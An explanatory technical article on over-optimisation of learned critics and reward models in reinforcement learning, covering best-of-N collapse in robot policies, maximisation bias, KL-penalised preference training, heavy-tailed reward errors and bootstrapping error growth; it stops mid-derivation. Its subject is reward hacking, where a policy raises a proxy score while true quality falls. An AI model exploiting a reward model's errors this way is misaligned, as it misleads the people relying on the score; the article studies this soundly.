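# Over-exploitation of learned critics and reward models in policy training

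## Policies trained against a learned score

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called a policy or actor, to choose actions that earn a high reward. Often nobody can measure the quality of an action directly, so engineers train a second model to estimate it and then adjust the policy to raise the estimate. In robotics and control, the second model is usually a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow an action. In language-model training, it is usually a reward model, which scores a whole response as a stand-in for human judgement. Both estimates contain errors. Over-exploitation means optimising a policy so hard against a learned critic that its estimated reward rises because of the critic's errors and not because its actions improve.

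In *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026) report a severe case of over-exploitation in simulated robot manipulation. Their policy, MolmoAct2, turns camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of arm movements. On its own, it succeeded in 75.4% of attempts on one suite of tasks. They then used best-of-N, which draws several candidate movements at each decision and executes the one the critic rates highest. With 4, 8 and 16 candidates, the chosen movement's estimated lead over the average candidate rose from 0.224 to 0.344 to 0.446, while the success rate fell to 10.4%, 2.0% and 0.6%.

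The critic still had some use. Success stayed at about 76% when the same team used it only to nudge the policy's own movements, and best-of-N with a different policy and its own critics gave small gains on most suites. Choosing among the policy's proposals was enough to cause the failure, without any training. Training a policy can cause a similar failure. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that two existing methods fell from over 80% success to near zero on a simulated task with a can, and attributes the fall to amplified critic errors. A sharp fall of this kind during training is called a training collapse, whether or not the run later recovers.

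### Returns and critics

A policy acts in steps. At each step it receives a state $s$, for a robot typically camera images and joint positions, and it maps that state to a distribution over actions, $\pi(a \mid s)$. The robot executes an action $a$ drawn from this distribution, the environment moves to a new state $s'$, and a reward function returns a number $r$. Many robot policies output a short sequence of movements at once, and the formulas below treat such a sequence as one action. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward for every step of delay:

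$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward ten steps away still counts for 90% of its face value. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it counts for a tenth of one per cent. The Q-function of a policy is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

Nobody knows this function for a real task. A critic is a neural network $Q_\phi$ that approximates it, and the usual way to train one is the temporal-difference loss, which Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026), in *OGPO*, use for fine-tuning robot policies:

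$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{B},\; a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\left[\Big(Q_\phi(s,a) - \big(r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{targ}}(s',a')\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

The part in the inner brackets is the target, which is one observed reward plus the critic's own estimate of all later rewards. Training a critic towards targets that contain its own estimates is called bootstrapping. The critic can then be updated before an episode ends, but an error in its estimate at $s'$ also passes into its estimate at $s$.

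$\mathcal{B}$ is the replay buffer, which stores past transitions, including those from earlier versions of the policy. Robot time is expensive, and the buffer lets the critic train on each transition many times. $Q_{\text{targ}}$ is the target network, a copy of the critic whose weights follow the critic's slowly. At each update, Kim and colleagues combine 99.5% of the copy's old weights with 0.5% of the critic's new ones. Without the copy, every update to the critic would also shift its own training target. *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022) describes a robot system that had no target network. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the critic's predictions were mostly too high. At $\gamma = 0.99$, they diverged, and after 40,000 iterations they lay between 50 and 55, very far from the true values. The lack of a target network may not be the only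 cause, since at $\gamma = 0.5$ the robot reached its goal only three times in training, which gave the critic few successes to learn from.

Policy extraction is the step that turns a critic into a policy. In its plain form it looks for the policy weights $\theta$ that maximise the expected Q over the policy's own actions:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{B},\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\,Q_\phi(s,a)\,\right]$$

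A computer can solve this formula without moving a robot, which makes the step easy to run. The formula also contains no reward, so the critic's score alone determines which action is chosen. In a simulated kitchen task, *Policy Agnostic RL* (2024) tested a search procedure that samples actions, keeps the best-rated ones and samples again around them. Rewards in this task are never positive, so no true Q-value can exceed zero, yet the search found actions with large positive predicted values. The next section explains how maximisation favours such errors.

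### Reward models and the KL penalty

A language model's answer to a question produces no reward that a computer can simply log. Developers instead show people two responses to the same prompt $x$ and record which one they prefer. They then fit a reward model $r_\psi$ to these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, which gives the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

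$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y_1) - r_\psi(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means 73%, a lead of three points 95%. Training minimises the negative log-probability of the choices that raters actually made, where $y_w$ is the response they preferred and $y_l$ the other:

$$L(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y_w) - r_\psi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

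The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning. The loss also constrains scores only for the kinds of responses that raters compared, and the reward model extrapolates for all others.

The developers then train the policy to raise the score, and they subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

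$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,r_\psi(x,y)\,\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses drawn from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy favours responses that the reference rarely gives. The objective has a known solution:

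$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_\psi(x,y)/\beta}$$

The weight $\beta$ determines how much a lead in score raises a response's odds against its rival. At $\beta = 1$, a one-point lead multiplies those odds by 2.7. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by about 22,000, although a one-point lead corresponds to only a 73% chance that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring response.

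The proxy score is the score that training maximises. Researchers check it against the gold score, a better measure of true quality. Over-optimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy score but lowers the gold score.

### Demonstrations, fixed data and fresh data

Training against a learned score usually starts from a policy that has already been trained. For robots, this earlier stage is normally behaviour cloning, which is supervised training on recorded actions, often collected while a person steers the robot. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning maximises $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over the recordings. The cloned policy copies the actions that are common in the data, whether or not they led to good results.

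Offline training adds a critic and learns from a fixed dataset, without further trials. In principle a critic can pick out the good parts of mediocre data, but Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) note in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that cloning with additional expert data often does better in practice. Online training lets the current policy act and adds the outcomes to the buffer. Offline-to-online training does one after the other. Dong and colleagues, for example, clone a policy from a dataset, improve it offline on the same dataset, then let it act while the buffer grows. Fresh data can improve a policy trained offline. *QT-Opt* (2018), an early large-scale grasping system, reached 87% grasp success from 580,000 recorded grasps and 96% after about 28,000 more by the current policy.

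Training a policy against a learned critic often works. *Q-VGM* (2026) started with a policy for a two-armed robot trained on 10 demonstrations per task, collected 100 attempts per task and then trained offline with a critic for 500 policy updates. In 20 trials per task, successes rose from 12 to 19, from 15 to 20 and from 13 to 20. The samples are small, but all three tasks improved.

Switching from offline to online data is risky. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) points out that a critic trained to be cautious is cautious only about the states in its dataset. A policy soon leaves those states once it starts to act. In the paper's experiments, soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, took 10,000 updates to shift towards actions that the offline critic had rated highly but the offline policy had avoided.

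Many of the robot policies in this literature are flow or diffusion policies, which build an action in several denoising steps. Demonstrations often show more than one good way to do a task, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and a network that predicts a single action may average them into a movement that nobody demonstrated. A flow policy instead starts from random noise. In training, the algorithm mixes a recorded action $a$ with noise $z$, as $a_\tau = (1-\tau)z + \tau a$, and fits a network $v_\theta(a_\tau, \tau, s)$ by least squares to the direction $a - z$. To act, the policy draws fresh noise and takes $K$ small steps, each adding $\frac{1}{K}v_\theta$, as $\tau$ goes from 0 to 1. A diffusion policy works similarly, using a network that removes a little noise at each step. These steps complicate policy extraction, because the critic's gradient must pass back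 through all of them to reach the policy's weights. Dong and colleagues say this calculation takes a lot of compute and is unstable.

### How a critic differs from a reward model

A critic scores one action in one state, and the correct score depends on how the policy will act afterwards, so it changes as the policy changes. A reward model scores a finished response, and the correct score for that response does not depend on which policy wrote it.

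This is why the usual training loop updates the critic throughout, on targets that include the critic's own estimates. Errors in those estimates can spread from state to state, which does not happen with a reward model. Online training also corrects errors. If the critic overrates a grasp and the robot drops the object, the bad outcome enters the buffer and later updates lower the estimate. *Policy Agnostic RL* reports results consistent with this. At the start of fine-tuning on a kitchen task, predicted values were far above the returns that the actions earned, and they were much lower later in training, when the policy performed far better.

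The correction can be incomplete. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) examined critics trained online on real robots while a person stepped in to fix mistakes. The critic in the existing method, HIL-SERL, overrated the poor stretches of successful episodes on all five tasks, by 0.019 to 0.114. Overestimates harm the policy when they are larger for some actions than for others. If the critic overrates every action in a state by the same amount, the ranking of actions and the policy's choice stay the same.

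A reward model usually stays frozen while the policy trains, so its errors do not compound, but policy training does not correct them either. An overrated response keeps the same score, however often the policy produces it, until someone collects new labels and retrains the reward model.

Some critics are frozen too. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) extracts the policy in a separate step that does not affect the critic, and the critic in the best-of-N failure also stayed fixed. A frozen critic has the same weakness as a reward model. *Shape Your Body* (2026) used one to search for better robot bodies rather than better policies. When nothing kept the search near its starting point, the robots' actual return collapsed after 10 to 20 iterations while the predicted value kept rising.

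### A wrong score and a wrong reward

A hand-written reward can also be wrong, and an accurate critic won't fix that. For example, the tasks in Patil and colleagues subtract one point for every step until the robot finishes, so the reward itself encourages some of the haste in the resulting policies. Researchers can distinguish the two cases fairly cleanly, at least in simulation, by replacing the learned score with the exact quantity it is supposed to estimate and training again. If the bad behaviour disappears, the learned score was at fault, but if it persists under thorough training, the problem is probably the reward.

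In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on a simulated robot told to open the middle one of several drawers. They first trained the policy against Robometer, a frozen reward model that scores an execution from eight camera frames. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When they used the simulator's own task-completion signal instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 (margin of error 3.6). The increase in wrong-drawer failures under Robometer therefore came mainly from errors in its scores.

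The completion signal also has a gap. It gives full reward for an open middle drawer even when the robot has opened the upper one as well. Luo and colleagues found that the share of executions that opened the upper drawer, successful or not, rose by 15.7 points under Robometer and by 5.0 points under the completion signal (95% interval roughly 0.6 to 9.6). If the smaller rise is real, the most likely cause is that the reward did not take the upper drawer into account.

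The test is harder to run on a reward model fitted to human preferences, because there is no exact quantity to substitute for the model's score. Suppose raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still push the policy towards confident errors. The diagnosis depends on whether the gold score is the raters' verdicts, against which the model has no error, or the truth of the answers, against which its error is large.

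## Why maximising an estimate selects its errors

An action can receive the highest score from a critic or reward model because it is good or because the model overestimates it. Overestimated actions are therefore overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones, even when the model's errors average zero.

To see this, suppose a state offers $n$ actions with true values $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$, and a critic's estimates are $\hat Q_i = Q_i + e_i$, where each error $e_i$ averages zero. Let $b$ be the truly best action. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for $b$, so

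$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat Q_i\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q_b\big] \;=\; Q_b \;=\; \max_i Q_i$$

The left side is strictly larger whenever some other action's estimate occasionally overtakes that of $b$. The excess is known as maximisation bias.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this overestimation as a major cause of failure in Q-learning, an algorithm whose training targets use the highest estimated action value at the next state. They assumed independent errors spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. If all $n$ actions are equally good, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by $\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$ on average, which is a third of $\varepsilon$ for two actions and two thirds for five. If the best action is better than the others by more than $2\varepsilon$, the average excess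 is zero. They therefore expected large overestimates in fine-grained navigation, where many movements are about equally good, and small ones in games with few good moves. Controlling a robot arm is probably similar to navigation, since a slightly different movement is often just as good.

The bias arises from using the same estimates both to select the best option and to value it. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), Van Hasselt proposed a double estimator that separates these two steps, and found that it sometimes underestimates instead. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive. Bootstrapping can also make the overestimation accumulate across updates, as the next section explains.

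### What a noisy winner is worth

An overestimate need not make the chosen action worse. In an illustration with invented numbers, each candidate has a true value $V$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its estimate is $U = V + X$, where the error $X$ is independent of $V$ and has the same distribution. Best-of-N keeps the candidate with the highest $U$.

Independent variances add, so $U$ has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.414. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest estimate averages $1.414 \times 2.51 = 3.55$. Half of the variance in $U$ comes from $V$, which gives

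$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}$$

The winner's true value therefore averages 1.77, half its estimate, and the other half is error. This is still far better than a random candidate, which averages 0, and selecting with perfect knowledge of the true values would average only 2.51. Adding candidates also continues to help, as the winner's true value averages 1.09 with 10 candidates and 2.29 with 1,000.

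The gains come slowly, because the expected maximum of $N$ normal draws grows roughly like $\sqrt{2 \log N}$. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a general limit for true rewards that are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ in true reward, however good its proxy. For best-of-N, the usual formula for the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. With 100 candidates this is about 3.6, so the limit is about $2.7\sigma$.

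In their model, the amount of preference data also limits the gain. With $M$ comparisons, the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$, where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about any others. Beyond a certain point, a larger divergence budget therefore cannot increase the true reward without more data.

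### How a rare fault makes true value fall

We can add a fault to the same invented example by giving one candidate in 1,000 a true value of $-3$ and an estimate of $+6$. A sound candidate scores above 6 about once in 90,000 draws, so we can assume that a faulty candidate wins whenever one is present.

The chance that at least one of $N$ candidates is faulty is $1 - 0.999^N$. With 100 candidates this is 9.5%, and the expected true value is

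$$0.905 \times 1.77 + 0.095 \times (-3) = 1.32$$

The same steps give the other rows:

| Candidates | Chance of a fault among them | Expected estimate | Expected true value | True value without the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.21 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.78 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 5.48 | −1.05 | 2.29 |

Counting the rare cases in which a sound candidate beats a faulty one would change the $-1.05$ to about $-1.01$. The expected true value peaks at about 1.37 near $N = 60$ and then declines, while the expected estimate keeps rising. This is over-optimisation as defined earlier, with the true value as the gold score.

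The fault would have little effect on ordinary accuracy checks. It lowers the correlation between estimated and true value across randomly drawn candidates from 0.71 to 0.69, and a test set of 500 candidates has a 61% chance of containing no faulty ones. A critic can therefore pass these checks and still fail when a policy is heavily optimised against it.

Faults can also be much more common than one in a thousand. At that rate, a fault would decide only 0.4% of choices among 4 candidates. The robot policy that Kim and colleagues tested succeeded less than half as often with just 4 candidates, so its critic probably overrated bad movements that the policy proposed quite often.

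### What has to be true for a decline

Drawing more candidates shifts the winner's estimate upwards. If the average true value of candidates with estimate $u$, $\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u]$, always rises with $u$, the winner's expected true value can't fall. It can fall only if this average decreases over some range of high estimates. The same holds for KL-penalised training on a single prompt, which also moves probability towards higher estimates. In the first example the average was $u/2$, which always rises with $u$. In the second it drops to $-3$ at an estimate of 6.

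Errors that grow with distance from the data can produce such a drop. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, count a proxy as correlated with the true reward if the two correlate over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. The true reward could therefore be arbitrarily bad for a state and action that the reference policy never visits, without changing the correlation. Best-of-N offers some protection because it can only pick from what the reference policy proposes, whereas a policy trained by gradient ascent can move to actions that the reference policy would almost never produce.

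A proxy can also overrate a rare feature within the reference policy's range. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible outputs. Acceptability is the true probability that an output is acceptable, and the reward is 60% acceptability plus 40% a spurious feature that people rewarded in the preference data:

| Output | Probability before training | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
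|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, expected acceptability is 0.743. The worst output has the highest reward, even though the reward's correlation of 0.88 with acceptability across these outputs makes it look like a good proxy.

In the KL-penalised solution given earlier, a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Gans gives the starting value and the limit of extreme optimisation, where acceptability falls to 0.4. Two intermediate strengths show how it gets there. At $\beta = 0.1$, output A's lead of 0.14 over B multiplies its odds against B by $e^{1.4} \approx 4.1$, while C's lead of 0.02 over A multiplies C's odds against A by only $e^{0.2} \approx 1.2$. The probabilities become 0.771, 0.190 and 0.038, and expected acceptability is

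$$0.771 \times 0.9 + 0.190 \times 0.6 + 0.038 \times 0.4 \approx 0.824$$

Training has improved the policy, mainly by moving probability from B to A. At $\beta = 0.005$, B has practically disappeared, and C's small lead over A now multiplies its odds by $e^{4} \approx 55$. That more than makes up for C's initial rarity. A has a probability of 0.310 and C of 0.690, and expected acceptability is

$$0.310 \times 0.9 + 0.690 \times 0.4 \approx 0.555$$

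Expected reward rises from 0.552 before training to 0.594 and then 0.634. Both runs use the same reward model, so whether its error helps or harms depends on how strongly training optimises for reward.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy close enough to the reference policy for the reward model's errors to stay harmless. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can fail when the errors have a heavy tail. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, true utility plus error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential:

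$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

Their theorem assumes a reference policy whose rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. For any reward $M$ and any divergence $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a policy with an expected reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference policy below $\varepsilon$. The result for policies also assumes that each action leads to a fixed next state and that the return depends only on the final state. Text generation fits these assumptions well, since adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text and the reward model scores only the finished response. The theorem does not require error and utility to be independent. If true utility is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, policies can approach zero divergence while their proxy reward grows without limit and their true utility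 ends up no higher than the reference policy's.

The proof constructs such a policy. It picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Each such response is worth at least $t$, so the expected reward rises by about $c$ or more. The divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr(U > t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the required divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ rises. Suppose $\Pr(U > t) = t^{-3}$ and $c = 10$. A policy that scores above 10,000 once in every thousand responses gains at least 10 points of expected reward with a divergence of about 0.02. With a threshold of a million, the same gain requires a divergence of about 0.0003. If the tail were exponential, with $\Pr(U > t) = e^{-t}$, the required divergence would be close to 10 at either threshold.

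The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow under an ordinary KL penalty. The problem cannot occur if the reward is bounded. A language model with a finite context can produce only finitely many texts, so its rewards can never be strictly heavy-tailed, although they could behave that way over the relevant range.

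The evidence from actual reward models is fairly reassuring about heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked approximately normal. Scores for random token sequences were harder to interpret but consistent with a light tail. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its responses would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in expected reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the two reward models they tested are small and old by current standards, so heavy tails could still occur elsewhere.

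Light-tailed errors are harmless if they are also independent of true utility. The optimal policy weights each response by $e^{U/\beta}$, which is $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{X/\beta}$. Under independence, the error factor cancels out of the average of $V$, so the policy gains as much true utility as it would at the same $\beta$ without error, though it moves further from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that true utility then grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero, if it has no upper bound.

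Researchers have nonetheless measured over-optimisation in language models, as a later section describes. If the reward models involved are light-tailed, this probably happens because error and true utility depend on each other, an explanation Kwa and colleagues also favour.

In one example from Kwa and colleagues, true utility $V$ is standard normal and the errors depend on it only through their variance. Mediocre candidates, with $V$ between $-1$ and $1$, receive errors with mean 0 and variance 4, and all others receive no error. The proxy is unbiased at every level of true utility and its errors are light-tailed. Yet average true utility is about 0.87 for candidates with an estimate of 2 and only 0.29 for those with an estimate of 4, because nearly all of the latter are mediocre candidates with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that average true utility tends to 0 as the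 estimate grows. The limit is actually 1, since mediocre candidates near $V = 1$ need the smallest errors to reach a high estimate, but their conclusion that an unbiased proxy with light-tailed errors does not guarantee improvement still holds.

### Decline without any noise

True reward can also fall when the proxy contains no noise but points in a slightly wrong direction. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent each policy by its occupancy measure $\eta^\pi(s,a)$, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The expected return is the weighted sum $\eta^\pi \cdot R$. With finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Each reward function corresponds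 to a direction in this space, and the angle between two directions measures how much the two rewards differ.

Suppose training moves the policy in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between proxy and true reward is below 90°, both rise at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the polytope and can go no further in that direction. It then moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

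In this invented example, the true reward rises and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. A policy has two behaviours, each adjustable from 0 to 1. The proxy gives 1 per unit of the first and 0.5 per unit of the second, whereas the true reward gives 1 and $-0.8$. Starting from zero, training raises the second behaviour half as fast as the first. When the first reaches its maximum, the proxy is 1.25 and the true reward is 0.6. Training can then raise only the second behaviour, and by the time that reaches its maximum, the proxy has risen to 1.5 and the true reward has fallen to 0.2. The proxy is equally wrong throughout, but gains from the first behaviour outweigh the harm from the second until the first can increase no further.

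Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states, where a computer can calculate policies almost exactly. They generated random true rewards, blended each with another random reward to make proxies, and optimised the proxies with increasing strength. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That rate depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in real projects. But the experiments show that true reward can fall even without a neural network or a badly estimated critic.

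The geometry also gives a stopping rule. If the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy, no possible true reward can fall until the direction of training deviates from the proxy by more than $90° - \theta$. In the two-behaviour example, $\theta$ is about 65°, so the limit is about 25°. The turn at the face deviates by about 63°, so the rule stops training there. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also needs a reliable value for $\theta$, because the guarantee no longer holds if that value is too small.

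### Why a correct posterior mean would not cause a decline

Statisticians have a standard correction for overrated winners. The posterior mean of a candidate's true reward is its average given the data $D$ and a prior, which describes how rewards are distributed before anyone sees the data. If the proxy is $\hat r_i = \mathbb{E}[R_i \mid D]$, and the policy chooses candidate $i$ with probability $\pi(i \mid D)$ using only the data, then its expected true reward given that data is

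$$\sum_i \pi(i \mid D)\, \mathbb{E}[R_i \mid D] = \sum_i \pi(i \mid D)\, \hat r_i$$

The right side is the expected proxy score. Aouad and colleagues use this equality in their proofs. The equality holds for every such policy, however strongly optimised, so raising the expected proxy score by one point raises the expected true reward by one point.

In the normal example, the posterior mean is $U/2$. When candidates are scored by this mean, the best of 100 has an expected score of 1.77, which matches its expected true value. In the example with the fault, the correct posterior mean for an estimate of exactly 6 is $-3$, so the faulty candidates are no longer selected.

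Selection by score requires that candidates with the same score $U$ have an average true value $V$ equal to that score, or $\mathbb{E}[V \mid U] = U$. An unbiased estimate instead has errors that average zero among candidates with the same true value, or $\mathbb{E}[U \mid V] = V$.

The guarantee depends on both the prior and the model of the labels being correct. Reward models and critics rarely come close to meeting these conditions, especially for unfamiliar responses and actions, where their scores are extrapolations. Even when the conditions are met, the guarantee is only about the average over all the true rewards that remain possible given the data, so true reward can still fall in an individual case.

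The correction matters most when some estimates are less certain than others. Suppose true values again have mean 0 and variance 1. Action A has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.1, and action B has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4. Dividing each estimate by one plus its error variance gives posterior means of 1.82 for A and 0.60 for B. Policy extraction from the raw estimates would choose B, even though A has the higher posterior mean.

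## How bootstrapping turns critic errors into collapse

When a critic overrates an action, bootstrapping passes the inflated value back to earlier states, so the policy can choose badly long before the robot reaches the state where that action is available.

### The feedback loop

In this invented example, a robot trains on a fixed dataset with three states and a discount factor of 0.99. In state 1, one recorded action leads to state 2 and another ends the episode with a reward of 2. State 2 leads to state 3, where the only recorded action earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. From state 1, continuing to state 3 is worth only 0.98, so the robot should choose the action that earns 2.

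Suppose the critic assigns a value of 3 to an unrecorded action in state 3 that would earn nothing. Policy extraction favours high scores, so the policy switches to this action. The critic's target for state 2 depends on the value of the policy's new action in state 3, so the target becomes $0.99 \times 3 = 2.97$ instead of 0.99. One update later, the target for continuing from state 1 is $0.99 \times 2.97 = 2.94$. The policy then continues from state 1, giving up a reward of 2 to reach an action worth nothing, even though the dataset covers both actions in state 1.

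The loop can now repeat from a higher starting point. All the estimates come from one network, so raising them in states 1 and 2 can also raise the estimate for the unrecorded action, or for a more unusual action close to it. The policy moves toward that action, and the action's new estimate enters the targets. No transition in the dataset contains these actions, so no target corrects their values directly.

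*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) gave the name "extrapolation error" to the critic's error on actions the data does not cover. This error can be positive or negative, but maximising over actions tends to select the positive errors.

### How far a small bias grows

Suppose every backup, meaning every update of an estimate towards its target, adds the same bias $b$. The error in a state is then the new bias plus the discounted error in the next state:

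$$e = b + \gamma e \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

With $b = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the error settles at 10. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, that is ten times the highest possible true value. Starting from zero, the error grows to 6.3 after 100 rounds of backups and 9.5 after 300.

An error of 10 everywhere would leave the ranking of actions unchanged, but real errors vary. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, write $\varepsilon(s,a)$ for the error that each backup adds, and assume for simplicity that it depends on the dataset and not on the policy. The critic's estimate is then

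$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The second term has the same form as a return, with errors in place of rewards. A policy that maximises $\hat Q$ therefore seeks out states with large positive errors as if those errors were rewards. If the error is 0.1 in one region and zero elsewhere, staying in that region forever has an estimated value of 10, much more than finishing the task for a reward of 1.

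Errors that average zero partly cancel, so they accumulate more slowly than a constant bias. In *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*, Song, Park and Lee (2026) add random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each round of backups and prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the squared error eventually stays below $\sigma^2/(1-\gamma^2)$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the typical error is at most 0.71, compared with 10 for a constant bias of the same size. A low training loss can still be misleading, because it measures only the mismatch between neighbouring estimates. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) derives a typical error of about $\sqrt{H L}$ for a task with $H$ steps and a temporal-difference loss of $L$, so a loss of 0.01 over 1,000 steps allows an error of about 3.2.

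Both kinds of error shrink with fewer backups. One way to get there is to score a chunk of ten movements as a single action. The target then adds up ten recorded rewards before it uses the critic's next estimate, which it discounts by $\gamma^{10}$. The same bias now settles at

$$\frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99^{10}} \approx 1.05$$

This comparison favours chunks somewhat, since it assumes that the value of ten movements is as easy to estimate as the value of one.

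*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) trained critics on a simulated combination lock with horizons of 256 to 4,096 steps. Critics that bootstrapped after every step accumulated large errors, and tuning their settings didn't solve the problem. Adding up 64 recorded rewards before each bootstrap worked much better.

Later work has found drawbacks that the formula leaves out. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) calls the chunked backup unbiased, but *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) identifies a bias when the recorded behaviour could react within a chunk. A person steering the arm may correct a slip after three movements, but a policy committed to all ten cannot. In a small gridworld, Song and colleagues found that a chunked critic learned quickly but remained wrong in some intermediate states, while a single-step critic had large errors far from the goal. *Horizon Reduction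 as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a shorter horizon can even make it impossible to identify the best policy from the data. Chunks are probably still worth using on long tasks, but a tenfold reduction in accumulated error won't always produce a better policy.

### When values settle and when they diverge

The formula $b/(1-\gamma)$ assumes that each state–action pair has its own entry in a table. An error in the next state's value is then multiplied by $\gamma$, which is below 1, before it affects the current state's value, so the values settle, though possibly far from the correct ones. In a neural network, updating one estimate also changes others, including the next-state estimate used to compute its target.

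A simplified critic with a single weight $w$ shows what can go wrong. It estimates the value of a recorded action as $w$ and the value of the policy's next action as $\kappa w$. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. With a learning rate $\alpha$, an update on the recorded action gives

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(\gamma\kappa w - w) = \big(1 + \alpha(\gamma\kappa - 1)\big)\,w$$

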